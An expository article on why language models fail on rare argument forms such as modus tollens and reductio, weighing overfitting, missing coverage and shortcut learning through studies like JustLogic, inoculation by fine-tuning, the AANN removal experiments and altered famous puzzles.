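# Why language models fail on rare logical patterns: overfitting or poor generalisation

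## What overfitting and poor generalisation mean, and how to tell them apart

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Current models solve hard problems in mathematics and programming, but they can fail on short arguments whose logical form was rare in their training data or missing from it. Researchers have three main explanations. A model may fit its training examples so closely that what it has learned does not extend to new ones. It may have seen too few examples of the form. Or it may have learned a rule that works on common problems but fails on others. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and a low test score alone is not enough to tell which one applies.

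### The argument forms

An inference pattern is the logical form of an argument, apart from its subject matter. Most experiments on this question use a few patterns that logicians named long ago.

| Pattern | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If A then B; A; so B | If the shop is open, its lights are on. The shop is open. So its lights are on. |
| Modus tollens | If A then B; not B; so not A | If the shop is open, its lights are on. Its lights are not on. So the shop is not open. |
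| Disjunctive syllogism | A or B; not A; so B | The keys are in the coat or in the car. They are not in the coat. So they are in the car. |
| Reductio ad absurdum | Suppose A; A leads to a contradiction; so not A | Suppose Anna took the early train. Then she was at her desk at nine. But her desk was empty at nine, and both cannot be true. So she did not take the early train. |
| Affirming the consequent (a fallacy) | If A then B; B; so A | If the shop is open, its lights are on. Its lights are on. So the shop is open. |

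Affirming the consequent is invalid because its premises can be true while its conclusion is false. For example, the lights may be on after closing time because a cleaner is working. In the other patterns, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The fallacy uses almost the same words as modus ponens, so it is useful for testing whether a model responds to the form of an argument or only to its vocabulary.

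### Three sources of error

A training set is the collection of examples a model learns from by adjusting its internal numbers. Developers usually train a language model for a long time on general text, then fine-tune it, which means training it for a shorter time on chosen examples such as worked solutions. A test set contains problems the model did not train on. These problems may come from the same mix as the training examples, with the same frequencies (an in-distribution test), or from a different mix (an out-of-distribution test).

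*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a guide for engineers, gives the example of a program that recognises cats. It is trained on a mix of internet and phone pictures, but its users care only about phone pictures. Its error rate is 1% on the training set, 1.5% on new pictures from the same mix, and 10% on phone pictures. Overfitting accounts for 0.5 points of the error on phone pictures, and the change of mix accounts for 8.5. To measure the second of these rates, engineers have to set aside some pictures from the training mix and not train on them. Many published evaluations leave out this measurement, so readers cannot tell how much of the added error comes from overfitting and how much from the change of mix.

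For a test on one inference pattern, the same split reads as follows, with E for the error rate:

E(pattern) = E(training) + [E(fresh, same mix) − E(training)] + [E(pattern) − E(fresh, same mix)]

The middle term is the overfitting gap, which statisticians call the generalisation gap. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines it as the difference between a model's error rate on its training sample and its probability of error on a new case from the same distribution. The final term measures distribution shift.

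A test set may not be fresh even if no model has ever trained on it, because developers may have adapted their models to it. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compares old test sets with new ones and includes the resulting bias, or "adaptivity gap". Scores on a famous logic benchmark may therefore be too high.

### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 990 modus ponens problems and 10 modus tollens problems. After training, the model gets 99% of the set right, including all 10 modus tollens problems. On new problems in the same mix, it gets 98% right overall but only 40% of the modus tollens problems. Its accuracy on modus ponens therefore falls only from about 99.0% on the training set to about 98.6% on new problems.

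| | Whole mix | Modus ponens | Modus tollens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 99% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Fresh problems | 98% | 98.6% | 40% |

The error on fresh tollens problems is 60%. By the formula, 1 point of this is training error, 1 point is overfitting and 58 points are distribution shift, so overfitting hardly matters on this reading.

But the training set included modus tollens, so we can also apply the formula to the tollens problems alone. Then the training error is zero, the drop in accuracy from 100% to 40% is an overfitting gap of 60 points, and no shift remains to explain. The model and its answers are the same in both calculations, and only the mix of problems used as the baseline differs. The overall gap looked harmless because tollens problems make up 1% of the mix, so a 60-point drop on them adds only 0.6 points to the total, though this is still more than half of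 the 1-point overall gap.

An ordinary test set would barely show the problem. A thousand fresh problems from this mix contain about ten tollens problems, and a score of 4 out of 10 is compatible with a true accuracy from roughly 17% to 69%. If the true accuracy on tollens problems fell from 40% to zero, the overall score would drop by only 0.4 percentage points. Researchers have to build a separate test to measure a model's accuracy on a rare pattern.

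When a speech recogniser fails on recordings made in cars, Ng recommends checking how well it does on the car recordings in its training set. If it does well on those but badly on new ones, the case for collecting more car recordings is stronger.

Real models show the same profile. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a language model on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In their dataset, MultiNLI, contradictions often contain negation words such as "never" and "nobody". Only 1,521 of the 206,175 examples have a sentence that contains such a word and does follow. When the examples were divided into six groups by answer and by whether they contained a negation word, the model got at least 99.9% of the training examples right in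 every group. On fresh examples it averaged 82.5%, but only 65.7% in its worst group. An image model tested on fresh celebrity photographs averaged 94.8%, but only 41.1% in its worst group.

If the ten modus tollens problems are removed from the worked example, the model has no training accuracy on modus tollens, because there is nothing to score. The overfitting gap within the pattern is then undefined, and the formula counts all the extra loss as distribution shift. So whether a failure is overfitting can have a clear answer for a rare pattern but not, at least in this sense, for an absent one. The model may still have fitted its modus ponens examples too closely, and this may hurt it on modus tollens, but we can no longer detect that by comparing seen and unseen tollens problems.

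An in-distribution test shows even less about patterns absent from the training data, because models with the same best possible score can handle those patterns differently. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained small models on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the models openings such as "abaa", which break the order rule and so never occur in training, and checked whether the completed strings still had matching counts. A normally trained model matched the counts 43.7% of the time. Two other models, one with extra training that encouraged matching counts and one with extra training that discouraged it, reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they matched the counts after these openings.

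### Why a perfect fit need not do harm

Large neural networks often generalise well even when they fit their training data perfectly, so a perfect training score is not enough to show overfitting. Classical statistics suggests otherwise, because a family of models flexible enough to fit any data will also fit the noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues review the best-known counterexample, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2017. Zhang's team replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones. Networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but did badly on new images, since there was nothing to learn. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also reached a low training error but did well on new images, so the ability to memorise random labels evidently did not stop them from generalising when the data contained a general pattern.

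When a model fits its training data perfectly and still does well on new cases, this is usually called benign overfitting. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation", because a model that does well on new cases has not overfitted in the ordinary sense. Many different functions fit the same training data perfectly but differ on other inputs, so how well a model generalises depends on which function the training procedure produces. In linear regression with at least as many features as examples, the standard procedure provably produces the solution with the smallest weights. The matter is less settled for deep networks. Many researchers appeal to a built-in bias towards simple functions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model with good generalisation.

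Something similar happens when reasoning models are fine-tuned. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and Blankevoort (2026) trained a model 128 times over on 400 long worked solutions, and compared it with the same model trained once on 51,200 solutions, an equal amount of training. The model that repeated the small set scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and the gains levelled off only when it had completely memorised the solutions. They consider the reason an open problem.

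"Benign" describes average performance, though. The MultiNLI model of Sagawa and colleagues fitted its training set almost perfectly and did well on average, but still did poorly on its worst group. They tried a training method that minimises the error of the worst group instead of the average error. On its own this barely helped, because a model that already gets every training example right has no error left to reduce. Combined with early stopping, which ends training before the fit is perfect, the method raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.0% to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. Early stopping with ordinary training gave no such benefit. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that larger models did no worse on their worst groups under ordinary training, and that larger pre-trained models did consistently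 better on MultiNLI, so size alone does not explain the problem.

### What each explanation predicts

If overfitting causes a failure, the model's answer depends on details of particular training examples. When a new problem resembles a memorised one, the model gives the memorised answer, whether or not it is correct. Rewording the problem to remove the resemblance but keep the logic should then restore accuracy, provided the model can also work out the answer. Small changes to the memorised problems themselves should instead lower accuracy, and experiments with Knights and Knaves puzzles base a memorisation score on this drop.

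It is often hard to establish what text a large model was trained on. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) combines counts of overlap between benchmarks and training text with newly written test items. It reports no link between exposure and robustness, which is evidence against memorisation as the main explanation in that study. However, the counts detect only verbatim copies and would miss a paraphrase.

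Missing coverage means that the training examples do not contain the evidence needed to answer the test problem. Work on two-step inferences defines this idea precisely. Adding a few examples should fix such a failure, and the improvement should carry over to problems with the same pattern but different subjects, wordings and lengths. This transfer matters more than the initial improvement, because two hundred extra modus tollens problems about shops would probably raise the score on modus tollens problems about shops whatever the original cause.

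A model may also learn a wrong rule even though its training data contain evidence for the right one. Suppose that in nearly all training problems, a "not" in the second premise goes with a "not" in the answer, as in "if A then B; not B; so not A". A model that simply copies the "not" will pass any test drawn from the same mix. It will fail on "if not A then B; not B; so A", which is also modus tollens and may well have appeared a few times in the training set. If this explanation is right, the model should score well in distribution but much worse when the same kinds of problems are sampled by a different procedure, so that the cue (usually called a shortcut) no longer matches the answer.

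These explanations can be true together. A model that treats negation words as a sign of contradiction and memorises the exceptions would get the rare MultiNLI examples right in training but many new ones wrong. The gap within that group would count as overfitting, although a wrong rule caused it. The three-part split shows where a model loses accuracy, but finding out why requires an intervention.

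### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed an intervention of this kind in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They start with a model that does well on the dataset it was trained on but badly on a challenge dataset, a set of problems designed to expose a weakness. They fine-tune the model on a small number of challenge problems, much as a vaccine exposes a patient to a little of the pathogen. Then they test it again on unseen problems from both datasets and distinguish three possible outcomes.

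If the gap closes while the original score holds, this suggests that the original training data lacked variety and that the model could easily learn what was missing. One challenge dataset added the irrelevant words "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each MultiNLI pair. A hundred such examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the original training set, closed over 90% of the gap for ESIM, an inference model of the time.

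If neither score changes, the weakness is probably in the model itself. This happened with misspelled words, and a version of ESIM that could read individual letters did no better.

In the remaining outcome, the original score falls, whatever happens on the challenge set. For example, training ESIM on a hundred examples from a numerical reasoning challenge set closed its entire gap but substantially damaged its original performance. The model had probably picked up a few regularities of the challenge set that conflicted with what it needed for the original task. A hundred sentence pairs seem too few to teach it arithmetic, and Liu and colleagues found that three crude rules about the phrases "more than" and "less than" answer 82% of that dataset correctly.

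The example also shows the main limit of the method. The held-out challenge problems come from the same distribution as the new training examples, so success on them cannot separate a general repair from a close fit to the challenge set. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, tested this with BERT, an early pre-trained language model. They generated sentence pairs such as "lasted more than 7 years" and "lasted more than 2 years". After about 10,000 training examples, BERT seemed to have learned the pattern, which by the rules of inoculation would mean the original data had a blind spot. They then trained it on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, using the same sentence templates. Accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. They suspect the model had mostly memorised pairs of numbers and how they compare.

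Fine-tuning on challenge problems also has practical limits as a test. If nearly all the problems have the same answer, the model learns to give that answer and little else. An unchanged score may only mean that the model saw too few examples. Liu and colleagues used at most 1,000, a tenth of what BERT needed for the numbers. The fine-tuning settings can also lower the original score. Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, searched for settings that worked for both tasks, and warned that models tuned without such a search are prone to forget the original one.

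The experiment by Richardson and colleagues is the closest to the subject of rare logical patterns. They generated six kinds of problems, including negation, quantifiers and conditionals, with up to 3,000 training problems for each kind. The test problems used different names of people and places. BERT's average accuracy on them rose from 47.3% to 98.0%, while it lost about 1.3 points on MultiNLI. By the logic of inoculation, BERT had lacked examples rather than ability. A weaker model in the same experiment reached only 71.7% and lost 6.7 points, so the conclusion applies to a particular model and not to the pattern in general. Richardson and colleagues left open how far the new skill extends beyond the generated problems.

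Chen and Gao (2022) examined that question for 36 kinds of inference in *CURRICULUM*. They split each dataset into easier and harder problems and tested whether models could adapt from one level of difficulty to the other. The models could not do so for 21 of the 36 kinds (58.3%). Conditional and Boolean logic were among the eight where they could, which favours missing coverage as the explanation for failures on simple logical forms. But problems differ in more ways than difficulty. Rozen and colleagues found that what BERT learned about numbers carried over well from simple sentences to complex ones but failed on a new range of numbers, so testing complexity alone would have made the improvement look general.

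## Argument forms that language models get wrong more often

In most experiments that compare argument forms, language models are most accurate on modus ponens and less accurate on modus tollens, disjunctive syllogism and reductio ad absurdum. One explanation is that people write modus ponens more often, so models see more examples of it in training. But people also get modus tollens wrong more often than modus ponens, so modus tollens may be harder in itself.

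### How JustLogic generates its problems

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JustLogic*, wrote a program that generates logic problems from seven argument forms. Four of these are modus ponens, modus tollens, disjunctive syllogism and reductio. The others are:

- hypothetical syllogism: if A then B; if B then C; so if A then C
- constructive dilemma: A or B; if A then C; if B then D; so C or D
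- disjunction elimination: A or B; if A then C; if B then C; so C

The program builds each problem backwards. It picks a conclusion C at random and then a form that can support it, such as disjunctive syllogism, which needs the premises "B or C" and "not B". To make the problem longer, it treats one of the premises as a conclusion and adds an argument for it. For example, it can derive "not B" by modus ponens from "if A then not B" and "A". The model then receives only "B or C", "if A then not B" and "A". Chen and colleagues call the number of argument forms in a problem its proof size, so this example has a proof size of two. Their dataset has 1,000 problems at each proof size from one to seven.

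Next, the program replaces the letters with random sentences from a database of about a million general statements, such as "dogs are capable of barking". It also varies the connecting phrases, using 15 ways to express a negation and 11 to express a conditional. The model then has to decide whether a statement is true, false or uncertain, assuming the premises are true.

The program combines and negates sentences at random, so most of the premises are factually false. This is deliberate, because if the premises were true, a model could often guess the answer from general knowledge without following the argument. "Doors are solids" is true, but the premises of one JustLogic problem imply that it is false. To check that general knowledge does not help, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questions without the premises. It got 33.7% right, almost exactly what guessing would give. On LogiQA 2.0,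 a dataset of exam questions, it got 52.1% right without the premises, while guessing would give 25%.

### Overall scores, and a rule that uses no logic

GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, got 65.6% of the problems right when it wrote out its reasoning first. Chen and colleagues later added an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, which got 88.8% right. The human average was 73.0%, but only 18 people took part, answering seven questions each, and their scores ranged from 42.9% to 100%. DeepSeek R1 was the only model with a statistically significant lead over people on the questions both answered.

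The prompt used for these scores names all seven forms, so a model has to apply them but does not have to think of them unprompted. When Chen and colleagues removed all mention of propositional logic, the accuracy of Llama 3 70B fell from 64.6% to 58.3%, while GPT-4o's rose slightly, to 67.4%.

The way the program chooses its statements also leaves a shortcut. A statement's content always appears in the premises when the correct answer is "true" or "false", but not when it is "uncertain", because those statements come from outside the argument. Chen and colleagues wrote a rule that answers "uncertain" whenever the content is missing and otherwise chooses between "true" and "false" by looking at the negation phrases. The rule does no reasoning and scores 79.6%, higher than seven of the ten models. (It reads the content from the program's symbols. A version that uses only the text scores 71.8%.)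 Chen and colleagues then rescored the models on the problems that the rule gets wrong.

| | Problems answered | All problems | Problems the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,050 | 65.6% | 55.1% |
| OpenAI o1 | 70 | 72.9% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 350 | 80.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,050 | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,050 | 88.8% | 83.2% |
| People | 126 | 73.0% | 77.8% |

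GPT-5.5 scores only slightly lower on these problems than on the whole set, so the shortcut cannot explain most of its score. DeepSeek R1 falls below the human average. People score higher on these problems, so they were probably not using the shortcut.

### Accuracy by form

Problems with a proof size of one contain a single form, so they give the cleanest comparison. But each model answered only one constructive dilemma and two to five hypothetical syllogisms of this size, which is too few to be reliable. Chen and colleagues therefore also looked at longer problems. Among problems of the same proof size, they compared those with a given form to those without it, and averaged the difference over the models.

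| Form present in the problem | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reductio ad absurdum | −10.4 points |
| Modus tollens | −8.0 points |
| Modus ponens | +5.7 points |
| Constructive dilemma | +6.1 points |

They describe this comparison as covering all 7,000 problems, but no model answered more than 1,050, so the estimates rest on less data than 7,000 problems would provide. The two methods agree moderately well. For the typical model, the correlation between a form's accuracy in single-form problems and its effect in longer ones is 0.51.

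The comparison holds proof size constant, but the forms still differ in other ways. Constructive dilemma always supports an "or" statement, whereas modus tollens and reductio always support a negation. The three forms on which models do worst, modus tollens, reductio and disjunctive syllogism, all depend on negation, while modus ponens and constructive dilemma do not. Some errors may therefore come from misreading a negation. For example, GPT-4o did not treat the premise "Some people mistakenly believe that most roses grow fairly rapidly" as a denial that roses grow rapidly. Other errors concern the form itself, as when Llama 3 70B tried to use modus tollens on a pair of premises that called for reductio.

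Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, made a tighter comparison by using two negations in both their modus ponens and modus tollens problems. The modus ponens problems have the form "if not A then B; not A; so B", and the modus tollens problems "if not A then B; not B; so A". The number of negations therefore cannot explain a difference in performance between them. Their disjunctive syllogisms replace the conditional with "A or B". The content is neutral, such as Jane watching a show and John reading a book, and the model has to say whether the conclusion follows.

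Wang and Shi tested ten open-weight models, whose internal numbers are public. They did not just record whether the answer was right. For these models they measured how much probability went to the right answer:

accuracy = p(right answer) / [p(yes) + p(no)]

In a statistical model that also accounted for wording and for differences between language models, the language models did better on modus ponens than on disjunctive syllogism, and better on disjunctive syllogism than on modus tollens. The table shows one of the ten language models, together with two commercial models and 710 answers from people. For the commercial models, Wang and Shi could only count right answers, on a sample of 2,000 problems, so the columns are not strictly comparable.

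| Form | Llama 3 70B | OpenAI o1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 77.3% | 100% | 100% | 90.1% |
| Disjunctive syllogism | 60.6% | 89.5% | 100% | 69.1% |
| Modus tollens | 51.5% | 77.5% | 91.9% | 62.8% |
| Affirming the consequent (correct answer: no) | 66.1% | 100% | 99.1% | 22.5% |

A similar gap appears when the arguments contain words such as "probably". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports 69.5% accuracy on modus ponens and 54.7% on modus tollens. For both forms, accuracy was higher on affirmative versions than on negated ones, which again suggests that negation is part of the difficulty.

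On short, everyday arguments, however, the gap has closed for some recent models. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, gave seven open-weight models 20 problems in each form. In a typical modus tollens problem, the premises are that rain makes the ground wet and that the ground is not wet, and the conclusion is that it is not raining. The models got nearly all the problems right in both forms. The correct answer to these problems was always "yes", but the four reasoning models (models trained to reason at length before answering) also rejected all 40 clearly invalid arguments in the same test, so they were not simply answering "yes" every time. General knowledge may have helped, because the conclusions are sensible, unlike those in JustLogic.

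Models that handle an argument form correctly in isolation can still misuse it in a long argument. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write formal proofs that a program could check line by line. The models often wrote invalid steps that they rejected when they were given the same steps separately. A lower score on modus tollens in a seven-part problem is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned the form.

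### Difficulty for people

The order of accuracy on the three valid forms is the same for people as for the open-weight models, although the human data are more limited. They show clearly that people do better on modus ponens than on the other two forms, but the difference between disjunctive syllogism and modus tollens could be due to chance.

Modus tollens is plausibly harder than modus ponens for any reasoner. In modus ponens, the second premise repeats the "if" part of "if A, then B", and the answer is the "then" part. In modus tollens, the second premise is "not B" and the answer is "not A", so the answer can't be copied from the first premise. One way to reach it is to suppose A, derive B by modus ponens, notice that B contradicts the second premise, and reject A. This takes two more steps than modus ponens alone.

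Older work on syllogisms also found that models and people find many of the same ones hard. These syllogisms have two premises with "all", "some", "no" or "some are not", such as "all bakers are artists" and "some bakers are chemists". *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM 2 models on all 64 types and compared them with 139 people. On the 27 types that have a valid conclusion, the best model got about 75% right and people got about 50%. The types the models got wrong were a subset of those that people find hard. For example, from "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people wrongly conclude that no artists are chemists. Only 3% of their answers gave the valid conclusion, that some chemists are not artists, and the PaLM 2 models also did badly on this type.

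But the larger PaLM 2 models did much better than people on several types. From "some B are A" and "no B are C", for example, people reach the valid conclusion (some A are not C) barely more often than by guessing. Human mistakes in the training text evidently do not limit what a model can learn from it. Later models have done better still. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), six of 14 models judged more than 95% of syllogisms correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%. That test used different problems, so the figures do not measure progress precisely.

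People and models differ most clearly on affirming the consequent. People accepted the fallacy more than three times out of four, while o1 rejected it every time. If models inherited their errors from human reasoning, we would expect to see that most here.

### Whether rarity is the cause

Chen and colleagues say that people use hypothetical syllogism and constructive dilemma more often than modus tollens, disjunctive syllogism and reductio, and suggest that this may explain the models' scores. They do not count the forms in any body of text. Their claim about usage is also open to doubt, because constructive dilemma needs three premises and has an "or" in its conclusion, while people use disjunctive syllogism whenever they look for their keys in one place and then another.

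Even a careful count of how often each argument form appears in training data might not show whether rarity causes the errors. If people find modus tollens hard, they may also avoid it in writing. Its difficulty would then cause both its rarity and the models' errors, so the two would be correlated even if rarity had no effect of its own.

Unusual wording, at least, seems to matter little. Wang and Shi measured the perplexity of each problem, which is high when a model gives the words a low probability:

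perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per word)

Higher perplexity was only weakly associated with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.09). Replacing the verbs and objects with invented words, as in "Lucille is sweeling prandates", roughly tripled the perplexity, but the differences between logical forms largely remained. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) found much the same with invented words in the style of Lewis Carroll. When judging which conclusions follow, its models averaged 83.0% accuracy in English and 84.4% in the invented vocabulary. These results count against rare words as the explanation, but they do not rule out rare forms, because an argument can have an uncommon form and ordinary vocabulary.

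Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each number appears in the Pile, the public dataset that GPT-J was trained on. They then asked GPT-J to multiply pairs of numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of numbers than for the least frequent tenth. It did over 20 points better when multiplying by 24 than by 23. Even the "rare" numbers in this study appear millions of times, so the problem is not an absolute shortage of examples.

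This is a correlation, and frequent numbers such as 10 and 20 are also easier to multiply by, so the result is ambiguous in the same way as the modus tollens result. The difference between 24 and 23 is harder to explain by ease of multiplication. The gap nearly disappeared when GPT-J converted decades into years, which only requires adding a zero. Frequency may therefore matter less once a model has learned a simple rule that covers every case.

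Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that in datasets that ask whether one sentence implies another, the implied sentence tends to contain the more common verb. This makes sense because general words are more common than specific ones. For example, "X whispers to Y" implies the more general "X talks to Y". A model can use verb frequency as a shortcut, but it will fail when the pattern is reversed. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, Llama 3 8B scored 74.0 on pairs that fit the pattern and 61.7 on pairs that reverse it. After fine-tuning on inference examples, it scored 85.2 and 62.5, so nearly all the improvement was on pairs that fit the pattern.

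Here, the common and rare words affect the answer by giving the model a misleading cue. The fine-tuning result suggests that adding more training pairs with the same bias would probably not improve performance on the reversed cases. If something similar happens with argument forms, models could get modus tollens wrong because they apply a habit learned from modus ponens, and not only because they have seen few examples of modus tollens.

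### Removing a pattern and retraining

An experiment can separate these causes by changing the training text. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, did this for the AANN (article, adjective, numeral, noun), a rare English construction in which a singular article goes with a plural noun, as in "a beautiful five days". The training text had about 100 million words, and 2,448 of its sentences, about 0.02%, were found to contain the construction.

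Misra and Mahowald trained small language models on the full text, and others on the same text without those sentences. They repeated other sentences to keep the amount of training equal. They then compared phrases such as "a whopping ninety pages" with four faulty versions, which swap the adjective and the numeral or leave out a word. Each phrase received a score:

score = (1 / length) × log[p(phrase, given the words before it) / p(phrase, from word frequencies alone)]

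Dividing by the probability from word frequencies keeps a phrase from scoring higher just because its words are common. A model passed an item only if the correct phrase scored higher than all four faulty ones, so guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full text passed 70% of the items, and models trained on text without the construction still passed 47%.

The search might have missed some examples, and the models could have learned from those. To test this, Misra and Mahowald imitated a search that missed 300 cases by replacing 300 of the phrases with a version in the wrong word order. The results hardly changed. Models also had trouble learning an artificial construction, even from direct examples. When every AANN in the text was put in the order of "ninety whopping a pages", the models passed only 37% of the tests for that order, compared with 47% for the real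 construction with no examples.

The models evidently learned the missing construction from other patterns in the text, which further removals helped to identify. Phrases such as "a few days" and sentences such as "five miles is a long way to go" also treat a plural quantity as a single unit, and together they are about 25 times as common as the AANN. Removing them as well made unseen AANNs 36.5% less likely on average. The models also learned from the general tendency of adjectives to follow "a" or "an" much more often than numerals do. Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days", which look more closely related to the AANN, had almost no effect. Removing a large amount of random text did less damage than removing the related patterns that mattered.

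Direct examples still helped, especially varied ones. Misra and Mahowald split the AANN sentences into two halves, one with a wide range of adjectives, numerals and nouns, and one with more repetition. Models trained on the varied half generally gave higher scores to new examples. How well a training set covers a pattern therefore depends on the variety of examples and the presence of common related patterns, as well as the number of examples.

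The corresponding experiment for modus tollens would remove every instance from the training text and measure how far accuracy falls. A small drop would mean that models learn the form mainly from related text, perhaps from modus ponens and ordinary statements about contradictions. A large drop would show that direct examples matter, but it would not explain why accuracy is lower on modus tollens than on modus ponens when both are present. To explain that gap, researchers would have to train models on text in which the two forms are equally common and equally varied. Rarity would be the likely cause if the gap then closed, while a remaining gap would mean that modus tollens itself is harder to learn or apply.

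Finding the instances would be the main obstacle. Searching for "a", an adjective, a number and a plural noun is fairly simple, but modus tollens arguments are harder to find because people often leave part of them out, as in "she would have called if she were coming". Synthetic logic problems avoid this difficulty because their makers choose how often each form appears, but a model already trained on ordinary text has also been exposed to the forms there.

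## Famous puzzles with one condition changed

If overfitting causes the failures, a model should fail on problems that resemble memorised ones and succeed when the same problems are reworded. Famous puzzles suit this test because many websites repeat them with their solutions, while almost nobody writes down a version with the difficulty removed. The easy version can therefore be rare in the training data even though the original is very common.

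### Three versions of one puzzle

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) started from puzzles such as this one. An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can all the chameleons end up the same colour?

The chameleons cannot all become one colour. Each meeting lowers the counts of two colours by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both equal zero. Two counts can only become equal if their difference starts as a multiple of 3, and here the differences are 2, 2 and 4.

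Malek and colleagues then changed the 13 to 15, so the 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons can pair off and the whole island turns maroon. The researchers call this kind of edited puzzle an "unpuzzle". Another version keeps the logic of the unpuzzle but changes the story to one about 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. Whenever two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third team.

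Comparing a model's results on the original and the unpuzzle shows whether it does worse on the easier problem. The unpuzzle and its reworded version require the same simple idea, so comparing results on those two shows how much the familiar text matters.

The researchers, from Google DeepMind and Princeton, wrote 97 unpuzzles by hand and marked the answers themselves. All ten models they tested did worse on the unpuzzles. The table shows seven of the models.

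| Model | Original puzzles | Unpuzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

Many of the wrong answers visibly came from the original puzzles. OpenAI's o1 got 39 unpuzzles wrong. In 22 of these it gave almost exactly the original puzzle's solution, and in another 10 it used some material from the original. Of GPT-4o's 78 wrong answers, 63 contained such material.

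Some of the correct answers also relied on flawed reasoning. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 used remainders to show that the chameleons could not all become purple or all become yellow, and concluded that they could all become maroon. That conclusion is correct, but ruling out two colours does not prove that the third is possible. The answer never mentioned pairing off the purple and yellow chameleons.

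### How much the familiar text matters

The rewording test covers 64 unpuzzles whose answer is a number or a category. Language models drafted the new versions, and the researchers checked and sometimes edited them.

| Model | Unpuzzle | Reworded unpuzzle | Gain in points | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 52% | 19 | 48% |
| OpenAI o1 | 50% | 59% | 9 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 66% | 11 | 34% |
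| DeepSeek R1 | 67% | 73% | 6 | 27% |
| OpenAI o3 | 75% | 80% | 5 | 20% |

All nine models in this test did better on the reworded versions. o3's gain of five points is only about three problems out of 64, so it means little by itself, but the agreement between models is more convincing than any single result. It suggests that the familiar text causes some of the errors, since new wording would not help a model that could not handle the logic.

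The errors on the unpuzzles then split into two parts:

error on unpuzzle = gain from rewording + error on reworded unpuzzle

For GPT-4o, the familiar text accounts for 19 of the 67 points of error, or about 28%. The share is 18% for o1 and 20% for o3, and it is between 15% and 36% for all nine models. Most of the errors remain after the rewording and need another explanation.

This is a much smaller share than the written solutions suggest, where about four in five wrong answers from GPT-4o and o1 contained material from the original. The gain from rewording may understate the effect of memorisation, because a reworded version can still resemble the famous puzzle. The football problem has the same three groups and the same switching rule as the chameleon problem, so a model might reproduce the old solution anyway. The written solutions may also overstate the effect, because a model that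 cannot solve the problem might reuse steps from its training data.

Some wrong answers also differ from the answer to the original puzzle. One unpuzzle describes a drawer with ten pairs of green socks and asks how many socks guarantee a matching pair. The answer is two, compared with four in the original, which has three colours. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 11 because it treated every pair as different from the others.

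The selection of problems probably inflates the gain. Malek and colleagues told the people writing unpuzzles to check that large models still got them wrong, and to try again if not. But they normally kept a reworded version only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. They did not reword the original puzzles. Doing so would be a useful check on the same explanation, because rewording should lower models' scores if they solve famous puzzles partly from memory.

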